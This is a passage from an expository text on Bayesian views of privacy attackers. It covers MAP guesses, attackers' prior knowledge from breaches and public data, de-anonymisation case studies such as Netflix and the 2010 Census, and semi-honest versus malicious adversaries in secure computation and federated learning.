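These densities are priors from particular models. If an attacker used such a model, a detailed release could rule out the blurry candidates. A noisy release would leave them in, and the MAP guess could then be smoother than any real photograph. *Score-Guided Proximal Projection* (2026), an image-editing paper, reports this kind of over-smoothing and draws random samples from the posterior instead.

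The same problem occurs in machine translation, where the candidates are discrete and the choice of coordinates doesn't matter. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) considered the most likely translation essentially arbitrary, because the systems they studied gave even the top translations so little probability. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) recounts an earlier finding that the most probable translation was often an empty sentence. A likely reason is that the probability of a real translation is split among many possible wordings, while an empty sentence has only one form.

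Eikema and Aziz got competitive results by using the whole distribution to choose a translation, with a loss that rewards similarity to other likely translations. An attacker reconstructing a private message could do the same. The MAP guess would still have the best chance of reproducing the message word for word, but that chance might be negligible, and another guess might recover more of the content.

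### A guess without its probability

Even for a single yes/no secret, the MAP guess can fail to reflect what the attacker has learned. The interviewer's probability that the true answer is yes starts at 0.10 and moves to 0.036 or 0.25 after one answer. All three figures are below one half, so the best guess is "no" before the release and after either answer.

Over many respondents, this interviewer is right 90 percent of the time, exactly as often as someone who never heard the answers. Counting correct guesses would therefore reveal no leak, even though a spoken "yes" multiplies the probability that the true answer is yes by 2.5. If the interviewer repeats the question, with new coin flips each time, the guess changes only after the third "yes" in a row, although the third is no stronger evidence than the first.

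Suppose the same interviewer instead uses a loss that makes missing a true yes ten times as bad as a false accusation. The best guess is then "yes" whenever the probability of a true yes exceeds 1/11, or about 0.091. Before the respondent answers, the best guess is "yes". It stays "yes" if the respondent says "yes" and becomes "no" if the respondent says "no".

Bell and colleagues use this to design releases that are useful to statisticians but leave an attacker's decision unchanged. In their example with five numbers, where the attacker guesses whether the largest exceeds 2, they consider publishing a single bit indicating whether the underlying mean is probably above zero. This bit changes the posterior, but the attacker is wrong 24 percent of the time with or without it. Such a release protects against an attacker with that aim, but it may not protect against one who has a different loss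 or who can combine the bit with another release.

The problem gets worse when the attacker guesses a whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 unrelated people answer by randomised response, each with a prior probability of 0.10 that the true answer is yes, and 300 of them say "yes". Each person's true answer then has at most a 0.25 probability of being yes, so the MAP guess for the dataset is 1,000 noes. But the attacker expects about 100 true yeses, with a standard deviation of about 9. The chance that there are none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁸, so the attacker knows that the MAP guess is almost certainly wrong, even though it is the most probable dataset.

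A MAP guess reported without its probability can therefore understate what the attacker knows, as it does for the interviewer, or overstate it. The guess that Anna is 21 has a 98.5 percent chance of being wrong, but reported alone it looks like a discovery. An attacker can make a MAP guess even from a release that is independent of the data. That guess is the peak of the prior, and for a photograph it might look like a convincing face.

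For a discrete secret, the attacker can state the probability of the guess. For a continuous one, *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* suggests looking at the size of the highest-density region that holds, say, 95 percent of the posterior. In the salary example, this region runs from about 30 to 70 before the release and from about 57 to 75 after it.

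## Prior knowledge: breaches, public data and records already known

The examples so far used assumed priors: a 0.10 chance that the respondent's true answer is yes, and a normal curve centred on 50 for the salary. A real attacker could base a prior on past breaches and leaks, as Zhang, Fei and Chen (2024) suggest in *Deciphering the Interplay between Local Differential Privacy, Average Bayesian Privacy*. Other possible sources are earlier releases about the same people, public records with names, population statistics, a generative model of typical data, or copies of some of the training records.

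This knowledge can enter the attack as a prior density, a shortlist of candidates, a conditioning event or a starting point for a search. A salary survey supplies a density, a curve showing how plausible each salary is. A staff directory supplies a shortlist, and anyone not on it gets probability zero. A conditioning event is a fact F that the attacker treats as certain, such as the salaries of the other nine employees. The attacker replaces P(x) with P(x | F).

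| What the attacker has | How it usually enters the attack |
|---|---|
| A leaked copy of the target's record | A prior density concentrated around the leaked value |
| An earlier release about the target | A conditioning event: the posterior from the first release becomes the prior for the second |
| Public records with names | A shortlist of people or records that could match |
| Population statistics | A prior density |
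| A generative model of typical data | A prior density, or a starting point for the search |
| Other training records | A conditioning event |

In the attack that Refael and colleagues studied, the attacker used knowledge of the data's range, such as pixel values from 0 to 1, to choose where to start the search. A starting point doesn't appear in Bayes' rule, but it matters when a search could stop in many different places, as this one could. Refael and colleagues also found that a data holder could protect the records by shifting them all by a secret amount before training, though this protection would presumably end if the amount leaked.

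For images, attackers often have to build a prior from general knowledge of what pictures look like. In a 2022 paper on federated learning, Zhang and colleagues list attacks that favour smooth images, use the image's label, or require several reconstructions to agree. Other attackers train a generative network to produce data resembling a client's.

### Fresh and stale breaches

Suppose the interviewer from the randomised-response example finds the respondent's name on a clinic's patient list leaked in a data breach, and 40 percent of the people on the list have the trait. The interviewer's prior rises from 0.10 to 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3. A spoken "yes" still multiplies the odds by 3, so they become 2 to 1 and the probability that the true answer is yes rises to 0.67. A spoken "no" lowers it to 0.18. The MAP guess now matches the spoken answer in both cases.

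Without the release, the interviewer's best guess is "no", which is right 60 percent of the time. With it, the interviewer is right 75 percent of the time. At the old prior of 0.10, hearing the answer made no difference to accuracy. The breach has made the answer useful for guessing, although the mechanism and its ε did not change.

More prior knowledge does not always make a release more useful to the attacker. A single answer can change the guess only if the prior lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the leaked list had put the probability at 0.90, the interviewer would guess "yes" after either answer and be right 90 percent of the time, the same as with the breach alone.

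Outdated knowledge can also mislead the attacker. In the salary example, the published mean gave an estimate of 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and a broad prior pulled the guess down to 66. Suppose the attacker instead has an old payroll file that lists the salary as 58, and trusts this figure to within a standard deviation of 2. The employee has since had a raise and now earns 70. The old figure gets 6.25 times the weight of the new estimate, so the guess falls to about 59.7. The attacker also becomes more confident, with a posterior standard deviation of about 1.9 instead of 4.5, even though the true salary is more than five posterior standard deviations from the guess.

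A careful attacker might notice the conflict, because if the prior were right, an estimate would land 12 or more away from 58 less than 3 percent of the time. The attacker could then allow for possible raises by widening the prior's standard deviation from 2 to 8, which brings the guess back up to about 66.6. This kind of correction doesn't help when a candidate has a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so an attacker who leaves the right person off a shortlist will never identify them, however strong the evidence.

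### Matching a release to named records

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and told contestants that the data contained no private customer information. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

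The Netflix ratings were public, so the attacker's task was to find which record belonged to a given subscriber. An attacker who knows nothing about the subscriber has to treat every record as equally likely to be theirs, which leaves about 19 bits of uncertainty. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored each record by how well it fitted a few known ratings and dates. Matches on rarely rated films counted for more because they rule out more people. The researchers then gave each record a probability that grew exponentially with its score. This is a rule of thumb for the posterior, since they did not derive it from a model of how Netflix prepared the data.

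An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99 percent of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 percent. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight were enough for 84 percent if the films were outside the 500 most rated. An attacker could learn this much by talking with a colleague about films.

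The stale payroll file made the salary guess wrong because the attacker had only one noisy estimate to correct it with. In the Netflix data, the attacker has several correct ratings alongside a wrong one. The wrong rating lowers the right record's score, but another record would have to match most of the other facts to score higher, and most subscribers' records have no close match in the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method on a few dozen people who had publicly posted ratings on the Internet Movie Database. For two of them, the best match scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up, while the gap was at most 2 for nearly all the others. One matched record contained ratings that suggested the person's political and religious views. Nobody confirmed the matches, but gaps that large would be very hard to explain by chance.

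The US Census Bureau studied a much larger attack on its own data. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct individual records. Each record gave a person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, but no name. The researchers then searched commercial files that included names and addresses for people with the same block, sex and age. For each match, an attacker could add the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the named record.

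Only 37.1 percent of the records in the commercial files agreed with the census on the person's identity, block, sex and age group. The Bureau had bought the files between 2009 and 2011, and an address could be out of date by census day. To simulate a better-informed attacker, Abowd and colleagues also ran the attack with identities, blocks, sexes and ages taken from the census itself. They concluded that in perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy for 3.4 million especially exposed people. These people had a unique combination of sex and age group in their block, and their race and ethnicity differed from the most common ones there, so guessing the most common values would have been wrong for all of them.

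### Combining two protected releases

Outside knowledge can also come from another release that someone has tried to protect. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) studied k-anonymity, which makes details such as age and postcode less precise until each person shares them with at least k − 1 others in the table. It leaves the sensitive column, such as the diagnosis, exact.

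In their example, Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and recently visited two hospitals. Each hospital publishes a k-anonymous table. Four records in the first table could be hers. One lists AIDS, one lists heart disease and two list a viral infection. Six records in the second table could be hers, and they list AIDS, flu, tuberculosis twice and cancer twice. With each matching record equally likely, the first table gives AIDS a probability of 1/4. Heart disease and viral infection don't appear in the six records from the second table. If she went to both hospitals for the same condition, those two diagnoses therefore have a likelihood of zero, and the probability of AIDS rises to 1.

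Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two census datasets. They drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately with k = 5. An attacker who combined the two anonymised samples could work out the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in one dataset and about 60 percent in the other. In the second dataset, the attacker could narrow the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for around 95 percent of them. Larger values of k made the attack less effective, while adding a third and fourth release made it more effective when k was small.

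These figures assume that the attacker can always find the right group in each table. For one of the anonymisation methods, a simple rule found the right group for only about 70 percent of people, so a real attack might do worse. The method is vulnerable because it publishes exact sensitive values, which let an attacker rule out any value not listed, whereas randomised response never completely rules out either answer.

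### Popular passwords and typical names

An attacker who knows nothing about the target can still use knowledge of people in general. A random nine-digit number has a prior probability of one in a billion, but people don't choose passwords at random. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, cite a count of breached passwords in which "123456789" appears about 43 million times. They also built a prior for names missing from company emails by using GPT-2, an early language model, to score how well each candidate name fitted the surrounding text.

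They then calculated the largest ε that would protect the most probable secret of each kind. They measured risk as the rise in the attacker's chance of success divided by the largest possible rise, and wanted to keep it at or below 0.05. The largest ε that met this target was 17.8 for random nine-digit numbers, 2.37 for names and 0.25 for numerical passwords. At ε = 1, the upper bound on the risk was 0.24 for the most popular password but far below 0.05 for a typical one.

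A company that tests its model only with random numbers could therefore greatly underestimate the danger to someone with a common password. However, these are upper limits, and the attacks that Swanberg and colleagues ran on GPT-2 often fell well short of them. The calculations also assume that the attacker has exactly the right prior. It is an open question how the limits change when the prior is only approximately right.

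### Learning which attributes go together

Population knowledge can also include the relationships between attributes. Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, give the example of a 2025 breach at Columbia University that exposed the data of more than 870,000 people. An attacker could use the stolen file to learn how grades, finances and location are related among applicants, and use this to attack admissions statistics from another university, even if nobody in those statistics appears in the file. This attack is hypothetical, but the paper tests the idea on artificial data.

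In the test, a data holder has n records, each listing d yes/no attributes, and publishes the exact share of records with each attribute. The attacker sees these shares and a target record y. The target is equally likely to be a random member of the dataset or a fresh draw from the population, and the attacker has to decide which.

Write x̄ for the published shares and S_k for the attribute totals of k records drawn independently from the population. If the target is a member, the other n − 1 records must account for the rest of the totals. The prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds of membership are

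$$\frac{P(\text{member} \mid \bar{x}, y)}{P(\text{non-member} \mid \bar{x}, y)} = \frac{P(S_{n-1} = n\bar{x} - y)}{P(S_n = n\bar{x})}$$

To calculate the posterior, the attacker needs to know how likely every combination of attributes is. Oakley and colleagues describe the population with a Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram, with arrows between attributes that depend directly on each other, and a table of probabilities for each attribute. A program then computes the posterior exactly.

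The only prior knowledge older attacks use is μ_j, the share of the population with attribute j. They compare it with x̄_j, the share in the dataset. The likelihood ratio attack multiplies x̄_j/μ_j for every attribute the target has and (1 − x̄_j)/(1 − μ_j) for every attribute it lacks. The inner product attack sums x̄_j − μ_j over the attributes the target has. Both treat each attribute as separate evidence, which can cause large errors. Suppose the target has an attribute shared by 50 percent of the population and 60 percent of the dataset. This multiplies the odds of membership by 1.2, so even odds become a probability of 0.55. If the data contain ten copies of the attribute under different names, the likelihood ratio attack multiplies by 1.2 ten times and gets 0.86, although the copies add no evidence.

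Oakley and colleagues prove that the Bayesian attack is equivalent to the likelihood ratio attack when all the attributes are independent. They also prove equivalence for two populations in which half the attributes are copies, but only to a version of the likelihood ratio attack corrected by hand to ignore the copies. The copies are always in the second half of the record in one population but can be in either half in the other, where the proof handles each half separately. The Bayesian attack needs no such correction because the network already shows which attributes are copies.

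The attacker in the experiments has one of three levels of knowledge. The strong attacker knows the whole network, including the probabilities. The weak attacker knows which attributes depend on which, but must estimate the probabilities from m other records from the same population. The weakest attacker has only those m records and must work out the dependencies as well. The next table shows the strong attacker's AUC in percent, averaged over 40 random datasets with 20 member targets and 20 non-member targets each. Every population except the one in the first row is a standard test network.

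| Population | Attributes | Bayesian | Likelihood ratio | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half copies | 25 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| Cancer | 10 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| Earthquake | 10 | 59.4 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Asia | 16 | 76.3 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Survey | 14 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 81.5 |
| Sachs | 15 | 90.6 | 85.1 | 82.4 |

The Bayesian attack did best everywhere except on Survey, where it practically tied with the likelihood ratio attack. The AUC typically varied by about 10 points from one dataset to another, so each average is uncertain by one or two points. The 11-point gap on Asia is therefore much more convincing than the 3-point gap on Cancer. Stronger dependence helped the Bayesian attack. On Sachs, which describes proteins in cells, the attack's lead over the likelihood ratio attack was 2.9 points for loosely connected proteins and 5.5 points for a chain in which each protein directly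 affects the next.

The attackers with less knowledge did about as well. On Asia, with 10, 50 or 100 extra records, the weak attacker scored 77.0 to 77.3 and the weakest 76.8 to 77.0, compared with 76.3 for the strong attacker. Knowing less should not help, so their lead presumably comes from chance differences between the random datasets. Ten records seem to have been enough to learn most of what mattered about this small population.

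The datasets in this comparison had fewer records than attributes (at most 24 people), and the published shares had no noise. All the attacks got worse as the number of records grew, although the Bayesian one still did best. The exact calculation also becomes much slower with more records when the attributes are closely connected. So it is unclear how much an attacker would gain from using this method on noisy statistics about thousands of people.

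### The informed attacker

The informed attacker is the extreme case and knows every record except the target, as in the salary example. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) also gives this attacker the released parameters, the training algorithm with its settings, and sometimes side knowledge about the target, which the paper's mathematical analysis treats as a prior. This attacker does not have to average over possible values of the other records u, so the likelihood of a candidate z is P(r | z, u).

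The table below extends the salary example to attackers who know fewer of the other nine salaries. The attacker gives each unknown salary the same prior as the target's, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The known salaries also average 50, so the release gives an estimate of 70 in every row.

| Other salaries known | Standard deviation of the estimate | Best guess | Chance of being within 5 |
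|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 66 | 74% |
| 8 | 11 | 59 | 50% |
| 5 | 21 | 54 | 42% |
| 0 | 30 | 52 | 40% |

Without the release, the attacker has a 38 percent chance of guessing the salary to within 5. An attacker who is missing one of the other salaries loses two thirds of the gain from the release, and one who knows none of them learns almost nothing.

Balle and colleagues call the informed attacker unrealistic but give two reasons for assuming one. A defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones, because an informed attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and guess as a weaker one would. The same assumption is implicit in differential privacy, because the two datasets it compares differ only in the target's record.

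The first reason applies to how often the attacker succeeds, but not always to how much the release adds. In the earlier example of identical twins, an informed attacker who knows one twin's true answer already knows the other's, so the release adds nothing, but an attacker who knows neither can learn a good deal from the twins' two answers. Swanberg and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the attacker's priors for different people to be independent.

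*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker's outside information is this complete and accurate. Protecting against such an attacker also makes the release less useful. In the last row of the table, nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the other salaries, and very little comes from the company's noise. If the company could count on the attacker not knowing those salaries, it could publish the exact mean. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) also argues that differential privacy often overestimates the attacker's knowledge and so requires too much distortion. It studies attackers with limited knowledge, and limits what they can learn from many queries by randomly dividing up the records.

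Researchers sometimes assume a powerful attacker mainly because it makes a proof easier. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) gives its attacker the sum of all the other records' clipped gradients at each step, and acknowledges that a real attacker wouldn't have this. Subtracting that sum isolates the target's contribution, which simplifies the analysis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that strong assumptions may be needed for worst-case protection, but may also just reflect the limits of known proof methods. For example, analyses often assume that the attacker sees the parameters at every step of training, although developers don't usually release the intermediate ones.

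The main reply to the objection is that a data holder can't control what attackers learn later. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* itself warns that future releases can make assumptions about an attacker's knowledge false. Abowd and colleagues note that better outside data were available for the 2020 census than the commercial files they used for 2010.

In the salary example, suppose the employee whose salary the attacker wants leaves the company, nobody else's pay changes, and the company publishes the mean of the remaining nine salaries with the same amount of noise. The attacker multiplies each mean by the number of employees it covers and subtracts the second total from the first. The result estimates the departed employee's salary with an error whose standard deviation is about 6.7, even if the attacker knows none of the other salaries. The chance of guessing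 the salary to within 5 rises from 40 to 63 percent, compared with 74 percent for the informed attacker who saw only the first release.

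## The semi-honest attacker: what is assumed and why

Most of the attackers in the earlier sections only read a release and calculate from it, without interfering with the process that produces it. Cryptographers call such an attacker semi-honest. The term comes from secure computation, the study of how several parties can compute something from their combined private data without showing the data to each other. The parties agree on a protocol, which specifies what each must calculate and send at every step.

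A semi-honest attacker tries to learn more than allowed but must follow the protocol exactly. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) interprets this requirement strictly, so an attacker who chooses a number that should have been random has departed from the protocol. A malicious attacker, by contrast, may deviate from the protocol in any way.

Lindell uses the term "view" for all the information the attacker has, which consists of its private input, its random numbers and every message it received. The view replaces the release r in Bayes' rule. Several attackers may also pool their views, according to the secure-computation textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction*.

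When the clients in federated learning hold the same kind of records about different people, as phones do, the semi-honest attacker is usually the server, which sees each client's update. Zhang and colleagues study the case where clients hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop with shared customers might. Their attacker is a client that tries to work out another client's labels, the outcomes the model is learning to predict.

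### Behaviour, knowledge and computing power

The word "semi-honest" describes only how the attacker behaves. A full threat model also includes what the attacker already knows and how much it can compute. *MedHE* (2025), which proposes a way for hospitals to train a model together, states all three. Its server follows the protocol, has public data to combine with the messages it receives, and can run only polynomial-time computations.

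Each choice affects a different part of a Bayesian attack.

| Choice | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Follows the protocol | May depart from it | The likelihood |
| Knowledge | Population statistics | Every record except the target | The prior |
| Computing power | Polynomial time | Unlimited | How closely the attacker can calculate the posterior |

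What the attacker knows and how it behaves are independent assumptions. The informed attacker in the salary example knows nearly everything but only reads what the company publishes. *No More Guessing* (2026) studies the opposite case, a malicious server that alters the model it sends to clients but knows nothing about their data except the range each input can take.

Encryption shows why the attacker's computing power needs its own assumption. Suppose a client encrypts a one-megabyte text file with a 128-bit key, and an attacker intercepts the ciphertext. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so at most that many files could have produced the ciphertext. These are a tiny fraction of all one-megabyte files, and almost certainly only one of them is readable text. The exact posterior therefore puts nearly all its probability on the true file. An attacker with unlimited computing power could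 find that file by trying every key, but a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Cryptographers define secure encryption with realistic attackers in mind. Lindell explains the definition by comparing an attacker who sees the ciphertext with one who sees only the length of the message. Both may have outside knowledge, such as that the message is in English. The encryption is secure if seeing the ciphertext hardly improves the attacker's chance of guessing anything about the message. In Bayesian terms, the attacker does almost no better than the prior-only baseline, which is the success rate of the best guess made without the release.

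Noise gives a different kind of protection, which does not depend on limits to the attacker's computing power. For example, anyone can work out the posterior for randomised response by hand, and a faster computer would not improve on it.

### What semi-honest security promises

A protocol is secure against semi-honest attackers if they learn nothing from it beyond their own input and the agreed output. Lindell makes this precise with a simulator, an algorithm that receives only the attacker's input and output and must produce a fake view. If no feasible computation can tell the fake views from real ones, the attacker could have made up the messages from the input and output alone, so the messages can't have revealed anything extra.

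This has a simple consequence for Bayes' rule. Write v for the attacker's view and o for the agreed output, and suppose that the output isn't random and the fake views have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Then, once the output and the attacker's own input are fixed, the probability of the view no longer depends on anyone else's data x:

$$P(v \mid x) = P(o \mid x)\,P(v \mid o)$$

The last factor is the same for every candidate that could have produced o, so it cancels when the attacker compares them. The posterior after seeing the whole view therefore equals the posterior after seeing only the output. The protocol does not limit what the output itself reveals, and a Bayesian attack starts from that information.

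Secure aggregation, the main example in federated learning, lets a server add up the clients' numbers without seeing any of them separately. In one common method, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its own value and the other subtracts from its own. The table shows this method for the club whose three members' ages add up to 120. The members keep only the last three digits of each result, so numbers wrap around at 1,000.

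| Member | Age | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 21 | +310, +725 | 56 |
| Ben | 45 | −310, +88 | 823 |
| Carla | 54 | −725, −88 | 241 |

The numbers sent add up to 1,120, and the last three digits give the correct total of 120. Any other three ages with the same total would have been equally likely to produce these messages. The server therefore learns only that the average age is 40.

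But if Ben and Carla tell the server their ages, it can subtract them from 120 and get Anna's age exactly. The protocol is still secure in the semi-honest sense, because Anna's age follows from the colluders' own inputs and the agreed output.

A sum can also expose one client without collusion. In the model with one parameter per word, if only one client typed a certain word, the other clients contribute zero to that word's gradient, so the sum is that client's own value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this by revealing the total for a parameter only if enough honest clients contributed to it. The server can still see which parameters each client contributed to. The paper treats this as a minor threat, but in the word model it would show which words each client had typed.

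### Getting caught

*SMTFL* (2025) reports that most studies of federated learning assume either that everyone is semi-honest or that only clients are malicious. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the server is completely trusted.

One argument for assuming a semi-honest server is that it can analyse the updates on its own machines without leaving a trace, while tampering might get it caught. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that clients may collude but the server does not, on the grounds that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers, while clients may be anonymous.

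The semi-honest assumption sometimes describes the threat accurately. *A Pragmatic Introduction* gives the example of parties who act honestly but can't rule out that someone will break into their storage later. A thief who copies a server's logs a year after training can read every message but can't change any of them.

The risk of getting caught deters an attacker more when the tampering is easier to detect. Suppose the interviewer in the randomised-response example supplies the first coin. The respondent answers truthfully if it lands tails, so the interviewer could load it to make tails more likely. A wary respondent tosses the coin ten times beforehand and rejects it if it lands tails eight times or more. As before, the interviewer starts with a probability of 0.10 that the true answer is yes.

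| Chance of tails | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Probability of a true yes after "yes" | Chance that the respondent rejects the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fair) | 3 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.31 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.50 | 68% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 100% |

The interviewer can learn much more than with a fair coin only by using one loaded so heavily that it usually fails the check.

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that malicious servers in federated learning face the same trade-off. Such a server sends clients an altered model that makes their updates reveal more about their records. This can work even when a client averages over many records or uses secure aggregation. But Wang and Li reviewed the known attacks and concluded that none could be both highly effective and hard to detect, especially under realistic conditions.

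Some of these attacks add an extra layer to the network. The client's software will usually report an error or ignore the new layer, because it doesn't match the model the client expects. Other attacks set the existing parameters by hand, which can leave patterns that a client could look for. However, a check that works on one attack may miss another. An earlier paper proposed testing whether a single record dominates the gradient, treating scores above 1 as a warning. Wang and Li tried this on an attack that left obvious patterns in the parameters, and the scores stayed close to 0 because the attack was designed to expose many records at once, so no single one stood out.

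The hardest attack to detect was SEER, which uses training to find its alterations. It can recover an image from a batch of 512 without making the parameters or gradients look unusual. Wang and Li point out that SEER relies on batch normalisation, a network component that rescales each record's values using averages over the whole batch. Many newer networks don't use this component, and designers of federated systems often avoid it because it makes training less stable. SEER is also much less effective if clients take several training steps before replying. Wang and Li conclude that, with suitable checks, malicious servers are not a serious threat to federated learning in practice.

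That conclusion depends on clients running the checks. *No More Guessing*, published the following year, assumes that they don't, and that each client replies after one step computed on all its data, so it doesn't refute Wang and Li. But its attacker can't change the network's design and has no sample of similar data, so the attack is harder to rule out on those grounds. It is also unclear who would do the checking if the same company runs the server and writes the client software.

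Some cheating is impossible to detect. Lindell gives an example from oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender has two secret bits and a receiver learns one of them without revealing which. The receiver sends two numbers, one for each bit, and is supposed to create one of them so that it can't read the corresponding bit. A cheating receiver creates both numbers so that it can read both bits. The sender can't tell, because the numbers look the same either way.

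Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, propose a middle ground between the semi-honest and malicious models, in which attackers cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. The protocol must detect cheating with at least a stated probability. In their basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, so a cheater gets caught half the time. With ten copies, the chance rises to 90 percent. If a cheater who gets caught gains nothing, cheating at a 50 percent detection rate is worthwhile on average only if the prize exceeds the penalty. At 90 percent, the prize must exceed nine times the penalty.

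Aumann and Lindell did not assume that attackers avoid all detectable cheating, because some might accept a tiny risk of being caught. An attacker caught only once in a million runs could learn everyone's data in all the others.

The penalty also depends on whether the victim can prove what happened. With the protocol in *Calling Out Cheaters*, an honest party receives a certificate of cheating only if it detects the cheating. The certificate would convince a third party, such as a judge or an auditor, without revealing the honest party's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party.

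### A likelihood that the attacker can change

The semi-honest assumption also simplifies the mathematics. If the attacker can't interfere, there is only one mechanism and one likelihood P(r | x), so anyone who knows the attacker's prior can calculate the posterior. Lindell similarly notes that semi-honest parties use their real inputs, so the output doesn't depend on the attacker.

A malicious attacker first chooses some action a, such as loading a coin or altering a model, and the likelihood depends on it:

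$$P(x \mid r, a) \propto P(r \mid x, a)\,P(x)$$

The attacker knows which action was taken, so the attacker's posterior is as well defined as before. An interviewer whose coin lands tails 80 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 9 instead of 3. The difficulty is for whoever wants to show that the mechanism is safe, because an analysis that assumes a fair coin would give a probability of 0.25 after a "yes", when it is really 0.50.

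An analysis that covers malicious attackers has to hold for every action they could take, including actions chosen in response to earlier releases. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, a proof against semi-honest attackers deals with one known program, the protocol itself, while a proof against malicious attackers has to deal with every program that runs in polynomial time.

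When an attacker interferes, a defence can even help the attack. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a malicious client that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data. The paper finds that this attack may defeat both the standard defences servers use to resist bad updates and those clients use to protect privacy. In some cases, a misapplied defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 percent compared with the baseline.

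### Passive and active attackers

Another argument for the semi-honest model is that any system that fails against a semi-honest attacker will also fail against a malicious one, because a malicious attacker can always follow the protocol and analyse the messages. A successful semi-honest attack is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a proof of security against semi-honest attackers is weaker evidence of safety, because a malicious attacker might still succeed.

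One exception comes from how cryptographers define security. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, warn that a protocol can meet the definition for malicious attackers but fail the one for semi-honest attackers. In one example, Ben should learn whether he and Anna both want to work together, but he should learn nothing about her answer if his own is no. A very bad protocol would have Anna just tell Ben her answer, so he would learn it even if his own was no.

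The malicious definition compares the protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted third party collects both answers. Even there, a malicious Ben could learn Anna's answer by falsely saying yes. The bad protocol tells him nothing more, so it counts as secure under this definition. A semi-honest Ben whose true answer is no should learn nothing, but the protocol tells him Anna's answer. Hazay and Lindell fix the mismatch by letting the semi-honest attacker change its input too. The exception doesn't make the malicious attacker weaker, since Ben learns Anna's answer whether he is malicious or semi-honest.

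The semi-honest model is also a useful first step in designing protocols. Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, first builds protocols for semi-honest parties and then adds machinery that forces malicious parties to behave semi-honestly. Goldreich expects that even readers who regard the semi-honest model as "merely a mental experiment" will find this easier to follow. The University of Illinois notes describe general methods, called compilers, that automatically turn a semi-honest protocol into one that is secure against malicious parties. The resulting protocol can be inefficient, however. When Aumann and Lindell wrote their paper, very few protocols secure against malicious attackers were efficient enough to use.

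### One-off publications and false records

If a hospital publishes a finished model once, its readers have no protocol to follow or break. They can download the parameters and compute with them, so the semi-honest model seems to fit whatever their motives, unless a reader also supplied some of the data.

Suppose a website collects salaries, in thousands, from three people and publishes the exact median. The attacker controls two of the entries, and the third comes from a colleague who earns 70. If the attacker enters true salaries of 48 and 52, the median is 52, and the attacker learns only that the colleague earns at least 52. If the attacker instead enters 0 and 1,000, the median is 70, which is the colleague's exact salary.

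False entries would not help if the website published the mean, because the attacker could subtract the two known entries whatever their values. A neural network is more like the median, because the effect of one record on the finished model depends on the other records. Someone who can insert false records may therefore be able to make a target's record easier to detect.

A client in federated learning can train on false records while carrying out every calculation correctly and sending messages in the right form. Lindell's definition excludes this client, because a semi-honest party has to use its real input. Even cryptography that is secure against malicious attackers doesn't prevent this, because in the ideal version that it tries to match, a party can lie to the trusted third party about its data.

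Differential privacy covers false records because its inequality applies to every pair of datasets that differ in one record, even if an attacker invented all the others. The mechanism must therefore add enough noise for the worst possible dataset. If salaries can range from 0 to 1,000, changing one of three entries can move the median by as much as 1,000, but the mean by only about 333. One reason to plan for the worst case is that an attacker may be able to create it by inserting extreme values.

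### Protection against a malicious server

Verification can limit tampering. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and aims to detect a malicious one that drops updates, changes them or returns the wrong model, provided at least one server is honest. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) aims to detect a server that sends different models to different users to learn from the differences in their replies. Checking only that everyone received the same model would miss a server that made the same change for everyone. Even with perfect verification, the server can still analyse the correct total.

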